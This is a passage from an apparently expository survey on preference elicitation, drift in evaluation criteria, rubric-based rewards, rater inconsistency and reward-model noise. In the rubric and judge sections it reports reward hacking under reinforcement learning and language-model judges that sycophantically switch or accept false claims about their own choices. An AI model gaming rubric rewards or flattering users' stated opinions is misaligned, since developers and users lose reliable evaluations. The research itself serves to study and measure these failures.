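Blair and colleagues see such changes as part of the purpose. They argue that people form preferences as they meet new situations, and that reflection makes those preferences clearer. Public deliberation rests on a similar idea. If a friend points out that an agent is trampling someone else's orchard and you then object, you may have cared about this all along and failed to notice it, so the friend has not necessarily manipulated you. But people also tend to go along with suggestions, so a designer can't assume that every change of mind during an interview reflects something the person already cared about.

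Li and colleagues looked for such an influence by comparing the test answers of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written descriptions. About the same share of each group said yes to each question. This is mildly reassuring, but with 20 to 30 people per method, the comparison could easily miss a small shift. It would also miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

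Asking again later would help to separate the two explanations. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 American adults complete two-hour interviews about their lives and opinions, then answer the same survey questions soon afterwards and again two weeks later. Predictions based on the interviews were more accurate than those based on demographic details both times, so the advantage did not come only from answers that the interview had briefly primed. But every participant had been interviewed, so the study could not have detected a lasting influence of the interview on their answers.

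A stronger test would randomly assign participants to three groups, suggesting garbage collection to one and respect for property to another, and leaving the third without an interview. All three would label the same scenarios straight away and again two weeks later. If the groups differed at first but not after two weeks, the suggestions had only a passing effect. If the difference lasted, researchers could then give each interviewed group the other's suggestion. People who were weighing reasons should end up with similar definitions whichever suggestion they heard first, while people who were being led would tend to stick with the first suggestion.

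Another way to check an interview is to compare the transcript with choices the person makes without an interviewer. Choices made before the interview are a poor standard if she has since changed her mind for good reasons. A more informative test would be whether the transcript predicts what she does in ordinary use weeks later, when no interviewer is there to remind her of what she said.

### Interviews with newer models

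More recent studies suggest that models still learn more from interviews than from people's short descriptions of themselves. In the current version of their study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's survey answers from different sources of information. The model predicted 69.4% of answers correctly from interviews, compared with 60.4% from demographic details and 59.7% from a paragraph that participants had written about themselves. Participants' own answers, given two weeks apart, matched 79.5% of the time. Writing the paragraph took far less effort than a two-hour interview, but even a random fifth of the interview transcript gave 67.1% accuracy.

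Adapting the questions to the person seems to matter less. A standard survey, with the tested questions removed, predicted answers as well as the interview did, at 69.3%. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive and fixed questions more directly by randomly assigning homeowners to one of two interviews about windows and doors. GPT-5.1 asked 139 people follow-up questions, while 154 recorded answers to fixed questions on the same topics.

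The follow-ups led people to speak for 8.1 minutes instead of 4.3 and to cover more themes, and people enjoyed the study just as much. On average, 24 adaptive interviews revealed about 112 distinct customer needs, and 24 fixed interviews revealed 76. Professional interviewers working with a separate group of 24 people uncovered 109 needs and cost about five times as much per interview.

The extra material did not improve predictions, though. Deng and colleagues gave a model each person's transcript, demographic details and personality scales, and had it predict how that person would rate the company's advertisements. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.743 with the adaptive interviews, 0.742 with the fixed ones, and about 0.73 with demographic details alone. Giving the model the person's response to one similar advertisement helped more.

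Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, found that interviews did not help with a harder kind of prediction, how a person will answer dilemmas in which values conflict. DeepSeek models interviewed 46 people for about an hour on topics from psychology, with three to five follow-up questions. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers using the full transcripts and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer would have scored 40.7%. For the 26 people who also answered fixed follow-up questions, predictions were less than one percentage point more accurate with the models' adaptive follow-ups than with the fixed ones, well within the margin of error.

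Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine wrong predictions of people's choices in multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of these cases, it found nothing in the interview transcript that favoured the person's choice over the other options. People had described their values and fears in general terms, which seldom shows what they would choose in a particular dilemma. For example, someone may say that she values both honesty and kindness without revealing what she would do when the two conflict. Asking about such conflicts in the interview might help more than improving the predictor, which could do little with such a transcript.

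GATE's early advantage therefore holds in part. Interviews still predict attitudes better than short self-descriptions do, but there is no evidence in these studies that adaptive questions predict people's choices better than good fixed ones. Park and colleagues also found that their interviews did not improve predictions of how people play economic games for real money. GATE's five-minute interviews had the advantage over these longer ones that their questions were about the same judgements GPT-4 then had to predict. A developer who wants an agent to book flights would probably learn more from two questions about flights than from an hour of questions about the traveller's life.

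### Clarifying questions before an answer

A clarifying question is a short interview of this kind, in which an assistant asks about a missing detail before it answers. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how such questions affect what people do with the answer. In the study, 180 people worked on everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, and the assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. The study's software assembled the answers from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance. Two of the three answers each person saw broke one of the stated requirements. For example, if someone needed a lock within a week and preferred to install it herself, an answer might recommend one that was suitable for self-installation but would take two weeks to arrive.

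People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer they received, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't been asked any, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% compared with 61%. Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers they received matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group got one of two options at random. The study therefore can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer.

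Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted an answer when the fault was in a part of the task that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They pointed out the fault in 23% of cases when a question had covered that part and 37% when none had. Here too, the parts they had been asked about suited them better, which may have given them less reason to look closely. Either way, an assistant that asks how someone wants to install a lock should also show the delivery date next to her deadline, since she may be less likely to check the date herself.

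## Revising evaluation criteria while reading outputs

Developers need criteria to grade outputs, but they often discover those criteria by grading. A rubric written before they have read many outputs can therefore miss problems they would want to penalize. Similarly, a traveller reading a proposed booking may notice a problem that no question had covered, such as an airport two hours from the city, and want the agent to avoid it in future.

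In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for the way a person's criteria change as she reads and grades more outputs. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

### How EvalGen chooses its checks

A developer can't read thousands of outputs, so she relies on checks that each pass or fail an output. A check may be a few lines of code that count words, or a prompt that asks another language model whether the text is concise. Such a model can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it judges, so EvalGen compares its checks with the developer's own grades:

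1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria. She edits, deletes or adds to them, and decides whether code or a model should check each one.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them all on the outputs.
3. While she waits, the developer gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that the candidate checks suggest are bad and outputs that look fine.
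4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best agrees with her grades, and leaves out any that fail too many good outputs. A report card shows how well the final set matches her grades.

EvalGen measures agreement with two numbers:

coverage = bad outputs that at least one check fails / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that at least one check fails / all good outputs

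A good set of checks needs both high coverage and a low false failure rate, because a set that failed every output would score 100% on both measures. Adding a check can never lower either number.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic tool that picks its own criteria. One task was to write descriptions of 100 products, and the other was to extract medical details from 84 doctor–patient conversations without identifying anyone. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all their grades and EvalGen received 16 per task.

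| Task | Tool | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |
| Medical details | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical details | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |

On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria that people had chosen, caught more bad outputs than SPADE's nine automatic ones. To find negative remarks, SPADE searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen had a language model judge whether the whole description was positive. But EvalGen's checks still missed about 13 of the 49 bad descriptions and rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones. On the medical task, both tools missed two-thirds of the bad outputs. The researchers also chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and they may have known the common faults better than a developer who was just starting.

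### Nine developers and a list of tweets

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine people who had built products with language models use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The participants checked a prompt for extracting up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Eight were pleased that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, but five of the nine changed their criteria while grading.

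Participants sometimes added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and at other times they reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One participant gave some outputs a thumbs down only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another regretted choosing criteria before grading any outputs and told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

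Some disagreements came from ambiguous wording. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags. For one participant, this meant that the model should not pick out Nike if the tweet contained "#Nike". Another wanted Nike in the list, but without the hash symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol. More grades would not have helped the first participant, because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation of the criterion. The nine participants gave an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether the checks agreed with their grades.

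Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on firm criteria after another hour, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep arriving. The researchers compare this to courts, which never completely settle their standards, and to teachers, who revise a marking scheme as they find common errors and then regrade earlier work. The study had only nine volunteers and one short session, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is or how long it lasts.

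The models in the study are also old. A current model would make fewer mistakes with tweets and write better checks, but the developer would still have to decide whether "#Nike" counts. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tests drift over a longer period. In each of two rounds, scientists rated AI-generated research ideas and control ideas. The researchers subtracted each scientist's change on the control ideas from the second-round ratings of the AI's ideas. If a scientist rated the control ideas one point higher in the second round and the AI's new ideas one point higher than its old ones, the correction would leave no improvement. Without the correction, a developer who had tuned the system between rounds could conclude that it had improved when the scientist had only become more generous.

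### Who writes the criteria, and when

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from people before and after showing them outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had previously received help with their diet or mathematics. Each person read a prompt, such as a request for advice on a breakfast cereal, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers and revised their criteria or added more. Five language models did the same.

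Before reading any answers, the experts drew on professional knowledge not in the prompt. One dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay users cared more about plain language, layout and cost, while the models mostly restated the prompt.

Reading the answers drew the experts' attention to presentation. Before reading them, the dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The experts also added criteria in response to mistakes. One dietitian added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended diets she considered potentially harmful.

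All three groups also began writing criteria that described features the answers already had. This is risky when the answers are flawed, and the models were especially prone to it. In one algebra task, a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step, while a model that had read the same answers added a criterion rewarding a breakdown of the next steps.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend involving people at different stages. Experts would write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if the budget allows, return later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users would contribute during usability tests, when they are reading outputs anyway. Models would draft basic checks from the prompt and help people turn vague wishes into precise criteria. This division of labour seems sensible, but the researchers haven't tested whether it improves evaluations. They collected the models' criteria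 in August 2024 with deliberately simple instructions, so current models could probably do better.

EvalAssist, a tool from IBM, also lets people revise criteria and see how an AI judge applies them. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had 15 IBM employees evaluate news summaries, party invitations and answers to questions about company policy. The participants ran 131 evaluations, using open models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral as judges. When they scored outputs one at a time, their most common change was to make a criterion more specific (37% of changes). Another 18% of changes were switches to a different judge.

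Some criteria became so specific that they applied to only one example. For an article about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*, one participant required the summary to describe the dress and give its price and date. Participants also disagreed about what made a party invitation inclusive. Some thought it should name many holidays, others thought it should name none, and one checked whether the suggested gifts were within a $40 budget.

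Participants sometimes changed their own expected result to match the AI judge's, often because its explanation had convinced them. One said the judge had been more accurate and had exposed gaps in the participant's own hasty assessment. Such a change may correct a mistake, but it also raises measured agreement without improving the judge. If a person and a judge agree on six outputs out of ten and she changes two of her other answers to match the judge's, agreement rises to eight. A developer who wants to measure a judge's accuracy should therefore record her own grades before she sees the judge's.

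### Learning or overfitting

Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the drift they saw was genuine and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs people had read. They compare the second possibility to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and performs poorly on new data. A reward function tuned to one training set-up can have a similar problem.

Fresh outputs could help separate the two. Each participant would save her criteria before reading any outputs, and again after revising them while reading a first batch. Some days later, she would grade a second batch, from new prompts, as good or bad without looking at her criteria. One judge would then apply both versions to both batches.

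Suppose a designer's original criteria catch 12 of the 20 bad outputs in each of two batches, and her revised criteria catch 18 in the first. If the revised criteria catch about 17 in the second, she has probably learned something general. If they catch only 12, she has mostly described the first batch. The false failure rate matters too, because stricter criteria can catch more bad outputs by failing more outputs overall, including good ones.

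Reading the first batch could also influence how she grades the second. To check, the researchers could randomly give half the participants a first batch from a different model. If the two groups then graded the same second batch differently, the outputs they had read first would have changed their standards. With only 20 bad outputs per batch, one person's results would prove little, so the test would need many participants.

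### Turning criteria into rewards

A developer can also use a rubric as a training reward, and an overfitted criterion then changes what the model learns to produce. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard weighted sum, in which an output either meets a criterion or doesn't. The developer adds the weights of the criteria the output meets, including negative weights for faults, and divides the total by the sum of all the positive weights in the rubric. If two merits have weights of 5 and 3 and a fault has a weight of −4, an answer with both merits and the fault scores (5 + 3 − 4)/8, or 0.5.

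*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the formula that gives credit for avoiding faults and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The same answer scores 8/12, or 0.67. An empty answer, which has no merits or faults, scores 0 under the first formula and 4/12, or 0.33, under the second.

The weights can come from several places. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), developers set them by hand, learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria or adjust them during training. Small changes can matter. Suppose a rubric for health advice has two items, answering the question and pointing out risks, and a judge scores each from 0 to 1. Answer A gets 0.9 and 0.3, and answer B gets 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 2 and 1, A wins:

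A = 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.1

B = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

If the developer raises the second weight to 1.5, B wins 2.4 to 2.25. The order flips when that weight passes 1.2, although the answers and their scores on each criterion stay the same.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, changed weights in this way and trained models on the results. They started with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how Claude should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into a rubric, then revised the rubric with the help of other models until it had 329 items. Each item has a definition, a scale and notes for the judge.

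Some revisions separated behaviours that a single item had combined. For example, the researchers replaced an item on political balance with two items, one on how fully an answer argues the liberal side and one on how fully it argues the conservative side. They also rewrote an item on sycophancy because it looked for signs such as praise, which can be deserved. In the new version, the judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer and checks whether the model's assessment has changed. The researchers tested candidate revisions on held-out responses, checking that scores were consistent and that the items still distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones in the same direction.

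To set the initial weights, Gaebler and colleagues had three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, rank possible answers by how well they followed the constitution. They then fitted weights for 89 of the items to each model's rankings, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula. These weights reflect how the models applied the constitution rather than what people prefer. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings favoured sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this in the weight for sycophancy and correct it, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only a total score.

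For each set of weights, the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer to each training prompt from a small pool and trained the model to imitate it. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments moved all three models in the intended political direction, even on seven of the 25 topics that the researchers had left out of training. Penalising sycophancy made a model's rating of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. This also worked for arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions.

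Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The researchers expected a trade-off because they had chosen requests where the more helpful of two answers was less safe. A developer can use the weight to set the balance between helpfulness and safety, but neither the weight nor a constitution, even one drafted with the public, shows which balance is right.

In another test, the researchers altered the preference data to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the models they helped train, but the rubric-based reward passed on very little. The rubric has an item for whether people are treated differently by gender, but none for which gender benefits, so it can do little to reward the stereotype.

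Gaebler and colleagues measured sycophancy and gender bias directly from the trained models' ratings and recommendations. But they had a language model judge political lean, helpfulness and harm, so it is unclear whether people would notice the same changes. The trained models also learned from prepared answers. Reinforcement learning, which instead searches for high-scoring answers, is more likely to find ones that score well without being good.

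When a rubric adds up points, good presentation can make up for a wrong answer. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 point for each of five presentation criteria. A correct but badly presented answer and a polished wrong answer both get 5 out of 10. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this by labelling some criteria essential. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so the polished wrong answer gets zero. But a good answer can also get zero if the judge makes a mistake on one essential criterion.

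Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a kind of statistical model used to score exams. It estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of criteria it meets, and gives more weight to criteria that distinguish good answers from bad ones. On four sets of medical, scientific and general tasks, a small model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on average than one trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. This could help with a fixed rubric, but it can't add criteria that nobody has thought of.

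### A cycle for revising a rubric

Training produces outputs unlike those the developer read when she wrote the rubric, so she may need to revise it again. Shankar and colleagues note that any change to the prompt or the model can cause more drift. The revision process should let her improve her criteria without losing track of what each grade meant.

A developer could first save the criteria that she or an expert wrote before seeing any outputs. With every later grade, she should record the version of the criteria, the weights, the judge model and its prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that, in two datasets, moving to a newer version of the judge model made scoring more lenient on every criterion, while giving that newer model a stricter prompt lowered nearly all the scores. Without a record of these changes, she could think that her system had improved or declined when only the judge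 had changed.

The designer should read outputs from varied prompts, so that she doesn't write criteria that fit only one article or email. For each bad output, she should note which criterion it fails, or what is wrong with it if no criterion applies. A thumbs down alone doesn't show whether the fault was a hashtag or a made-up fact, and several of EvalGen's users asked to grade outputs on each criterion separately.

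After changing a criterion, she needs to regrade the earlier outputs it affects. Suppose she requires every item in a list to be a proper noun and marks 15 of the first 30 outputs as bad, 10 of them for a single stray item. She then relaxes the rule to "most items" and marks 5 of the next 30 as bad. A check that applies the new rule perfectly fails 5 of the 15 outputs she marked as bad earlier and all 5 she marked later, so its coverage appears to be 10 out of 20, or 50%. Once she regrades the first 30 by the new rule, only 10 outputs are marked as bad in total, and the check's coverage is 100%.

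A designer should set some outputs aside and use them only to test revised criteria. If she changes a criterion after studying these outputs, they are no longer a fair test, and she needs new ones.

She can stop when new batches no longer lead her to add criteria or change her grades much. Some inconsistency will remain, as it did among the ChatGPT users who judged the same pairs of answers twice. She can estimate her own by regrading a few outputs whose criteria have not changed.

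If a designer reads 40 new outputs and finds no fault that needs a new criterion, she can be about 95% confident that such faults occur in fewer than about 7% of similar outputs. She would have to read about 300 without finding one to get that figure below 1%. Forty may be plenty for a tool that summarises tweets, but a medical assistant that gives dangerous advice once in a hundred answers could easily pass the same test.

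## Whether a rater's answer expresses a preference

Developers assume that each grade they or their paid raters give an output reflects something the grader wants. Survey researchers have doubted a similar assumption about survey answers since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months later, gave answers unrelated to their first ones. People with no opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

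*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this work to the ratings used to train language models. It argues that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories, each with its own warning signs.

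| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Very different answers to the same item at different times, on content that gives nobody a reason to care | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference during the question, from whatever stands out | Different answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
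| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task or the output, or the interface distorts the answer | High marks for obvious failures, or answers that change with the order of the options | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | The same answer over time and across wordings, which also predicts choices and fits related views | Train on it |

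Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can look identical in the data, because both lead a person to give contradictory answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether the content gives anyone a reason to prefer one thing to another. A greeting doesn't, but a neutral answer to a controversial question does, since the same reader could find it balanced one day and evasive another.

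A constructed preference can still be useful. If a rater picks answer A over answer B in three out of four contexts, then under the Bradley–Terry formula this is a weak preference with a reward gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading when the contexts bring out different legitimate considerations, but not when the rater has no preference or when her answer depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which option appeared first.

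A rater can answer consistently and still mean something different from what the developer assumes. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could repeat their own answers every time, so asking the same questions again wouldn't reveal the difference. To find it, the developer would have to interview the raters or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

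Ghafouri and colleagues expect most comparisons in which one answer is clearly better to reflect stable preferences. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ChatGPT users who judged the same answers twice were likewise more consistent when they saw a big difference. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had called "much better", but only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had called "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers thought the slight preferences too unreliable to use in testing their model.

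### Conflicting ratings in two datasets

Few public datasets include the same person rating the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found some cases in PRISM, the collection of ratings and stated priorities described earlier, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

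The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It covers seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers say that four of them differ in ways that should affect the score. They also report that the median participant in PRISM gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs she rated, but this is doubtful too. A robustness check lists 43,933 similar pairs, or about 31 per participant. Each participant had about six conversations and saw up to four answers to each opening message, which makes up to 36 pairs of answers to the same message. Most of the pairs in the check may therefore be different answers to one message, and a rater who scores those differently is expressing a preference.

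Better evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified four others as artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 from the same person for a reply that only repeated the user's question. They thought only one case reflected a genuine but unsettled view.

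These proportions describe only conflicting ratings, because the researchers left out everyone who gave the same score twice. They also assigned the categories by their own judgement of the content. They classed all 18 conflicts over greetings and thanks as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine a preference about them. But some of these conflicts may have arisen because PRISM participants often saw several answers at once. A plain greeting could have looked excellent beside a garbled one and dull beside a warmer one.

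PluriHarms describes three of its seven pairs of requests as asking for the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for such a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

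A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may have disagreed. The first reactor prompt scored 15 points higher on average, so many raters apparently found it more dangerous. The wording alone could have caused the difference, or raters may have understood the two requests differently. The researchers also looked at four pairs in which one prompt should seem worse, for example because it describes cruelty to a cat more graphically. In 8% of cases, people scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher, which is harder to explain as a reasonable reading.

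### Whether filtering removes legitimate views

Ghafouri and colleagues next tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict on harm. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for prompts on one theme vary as much as her scores for a random mixture of prompts. The half of the raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. The paper's abstract presents this gap between the halves as the effect of filtering, but removing one half would move the average by only about 6.6 points.

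They also simulated panels of five randomly drawn raters, and took the majority's view of whether each prompt scored above 50. The main text reports that drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An appendix gives the number as 17 prompts, and reports that drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11.

A developer should hesitate before filtering raters this way, because the ratio doesn't compare two scores for the same item. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from mild to serious. One rater gives all of them 100. Another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and would give the same scores again next month. The first rater's scores have no variance within the theme, so that rater passes easily. The second rater's scores have a variance of 800, so she may fail, although she paid more attention to the differences between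 prompts. Removing her raises the average score from 80 to 100.

This could explain why raters with high ratios seemed more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues see the pattern as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be lenient, but people who distinguish mild prompts from serious ones will also give more low scores. The researchers found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, so filtering probably wouldn't exclude any one demographic group, though it could still exclude a point of view. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

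Repeating some items would help a developer decide whether to remove certain raters. If those raters give the same low scores a week later, they disagree with the others, and she should treat their scores as disagreement.

### Fifty raters and 200 swapped choices

Raters can also fail to recognise their own answers. In a choice blindness experiment, the researcher secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice. In a well-known version with photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

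Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with AI answers. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. After half of the comparisons, raters saw the answer they had chosen on a new page and had to justify their choice. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the other answer instead. Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters reported none.

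One rater had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". But only 21% of the justifications described the swapped-in answer, while 34.5% matched the rater's original choice and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks.

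Failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. The raters chose before the swap, and the next page showed a single answer with no letter to identify it. To object, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked and trust their memory over the software. The justifications that matched the original choice suggest that many raters remembered their reasons but didn't realise that the text had changed. To test whether the choices were stable, Wu would have had to ask the raters to choose between the same pairs again later.

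The experiment shows that raters rarely notice an error that reverses their answer, and that a fluent justification is weak evidence that they made the recorded choice. Asking raters for an explanation may even change what they want. Wu cites earlier research in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices.

### What reversed labels do to a reward model

To measure how much reversed answers harm reward models, Wu randomly reversed different shares of the labels in the same dataset, which has about 160,000 training comparisons, and trained models on the results. On unaltered test comparisons, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for one with 2 billion. The smaller model's accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9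 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts much of this. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If someone reverses a random 20% of the labels, A wins only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap falls to about 1.05. A still scores higher, so the model's accuracy on this pair stays the same, which makes accuracy a poor way to detect random errors. The smaller gap still matters in RLHF, because the language model shifts less towards the better answer when training also penalizes it for moving away from its starting point.

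Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The picks got worse as more labels were reversed. When half were reversed, the picks were no better than random, because such labels contain no information. But even the reward model trained on those labels gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

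Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways and counted how often the small model ordered a test pair differently from a model trained on the original data. Reversing the closest comparisons changed the order of about 40% of test pairs, while reversing the clearest changed 23%. Raters probably make more mistakes on close comparisons, so a small overall error rate could do more harm than a test with random errors suggests. The dataset was also noisy to begin with, as its creators had agreed with their raters on only about 63% of comparisons.

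### Language models as judges

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Wu had 15 models, released in 2024 and 2025, compare 200 pairs of answers and explain their choices, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

The models had an advantage over the human raters because the whole conversation remained in their context. When Wu let the models state only their choice at the start, without reasons, four of the 15 accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models rejected the statement almost every time, whether or not they had given reasons earlier.

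Open disagreement changed models' answers much more often. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. A developer who uses a language model as a judge should therefore keep her own opinion out of the conversation. Like the tests on people, these tests don't show whether a model's first choice was right, or whether it would choose the same answer in a fresh conversation.

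### Partial return and regret

Even a rater with a firm preference can mislead a reward model if the developer assumes the wrong formula for how she answers. Christiano and colleagues, who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, assumed that people compare the rewards earned within each clip. This is the partial-return model. The partial return of a clip σ is the sum of the rewards rₜ at each of its steps:

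R(σ) = Σ rₜ

A rater may instead judge how well the agent is acting. Let V*(s) be the most reward the agent can expect from situation s onwards, and Q*(s, a) the most it can expect if it takes action a first. The regret of a clip adds up what each decision cost:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Both models turn these totals into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the partial-return model, the gap in favour of clip σ₁ over σ₂ is R(σ₁) − R(σ₂). In the regret model it is regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁), with the order reversed because less regret is better.

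Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination, which is six moves away. In clip A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the destination.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best possible reward afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 9 = 41 | 40 | 4 |
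| B | −3 | 50 − 3 = 47 | 44 | 0 |

A is ahead by 2 on partial return, so raters should pick it 88% of the time. B is ahead by 4 on regret, so they should pick B 98% of the time. If people answer by regret and the developer fits the partial-return model, she will have to give extra reward to the moves in B to explain their choice. The agent may then learn to value those moves for their own sake.

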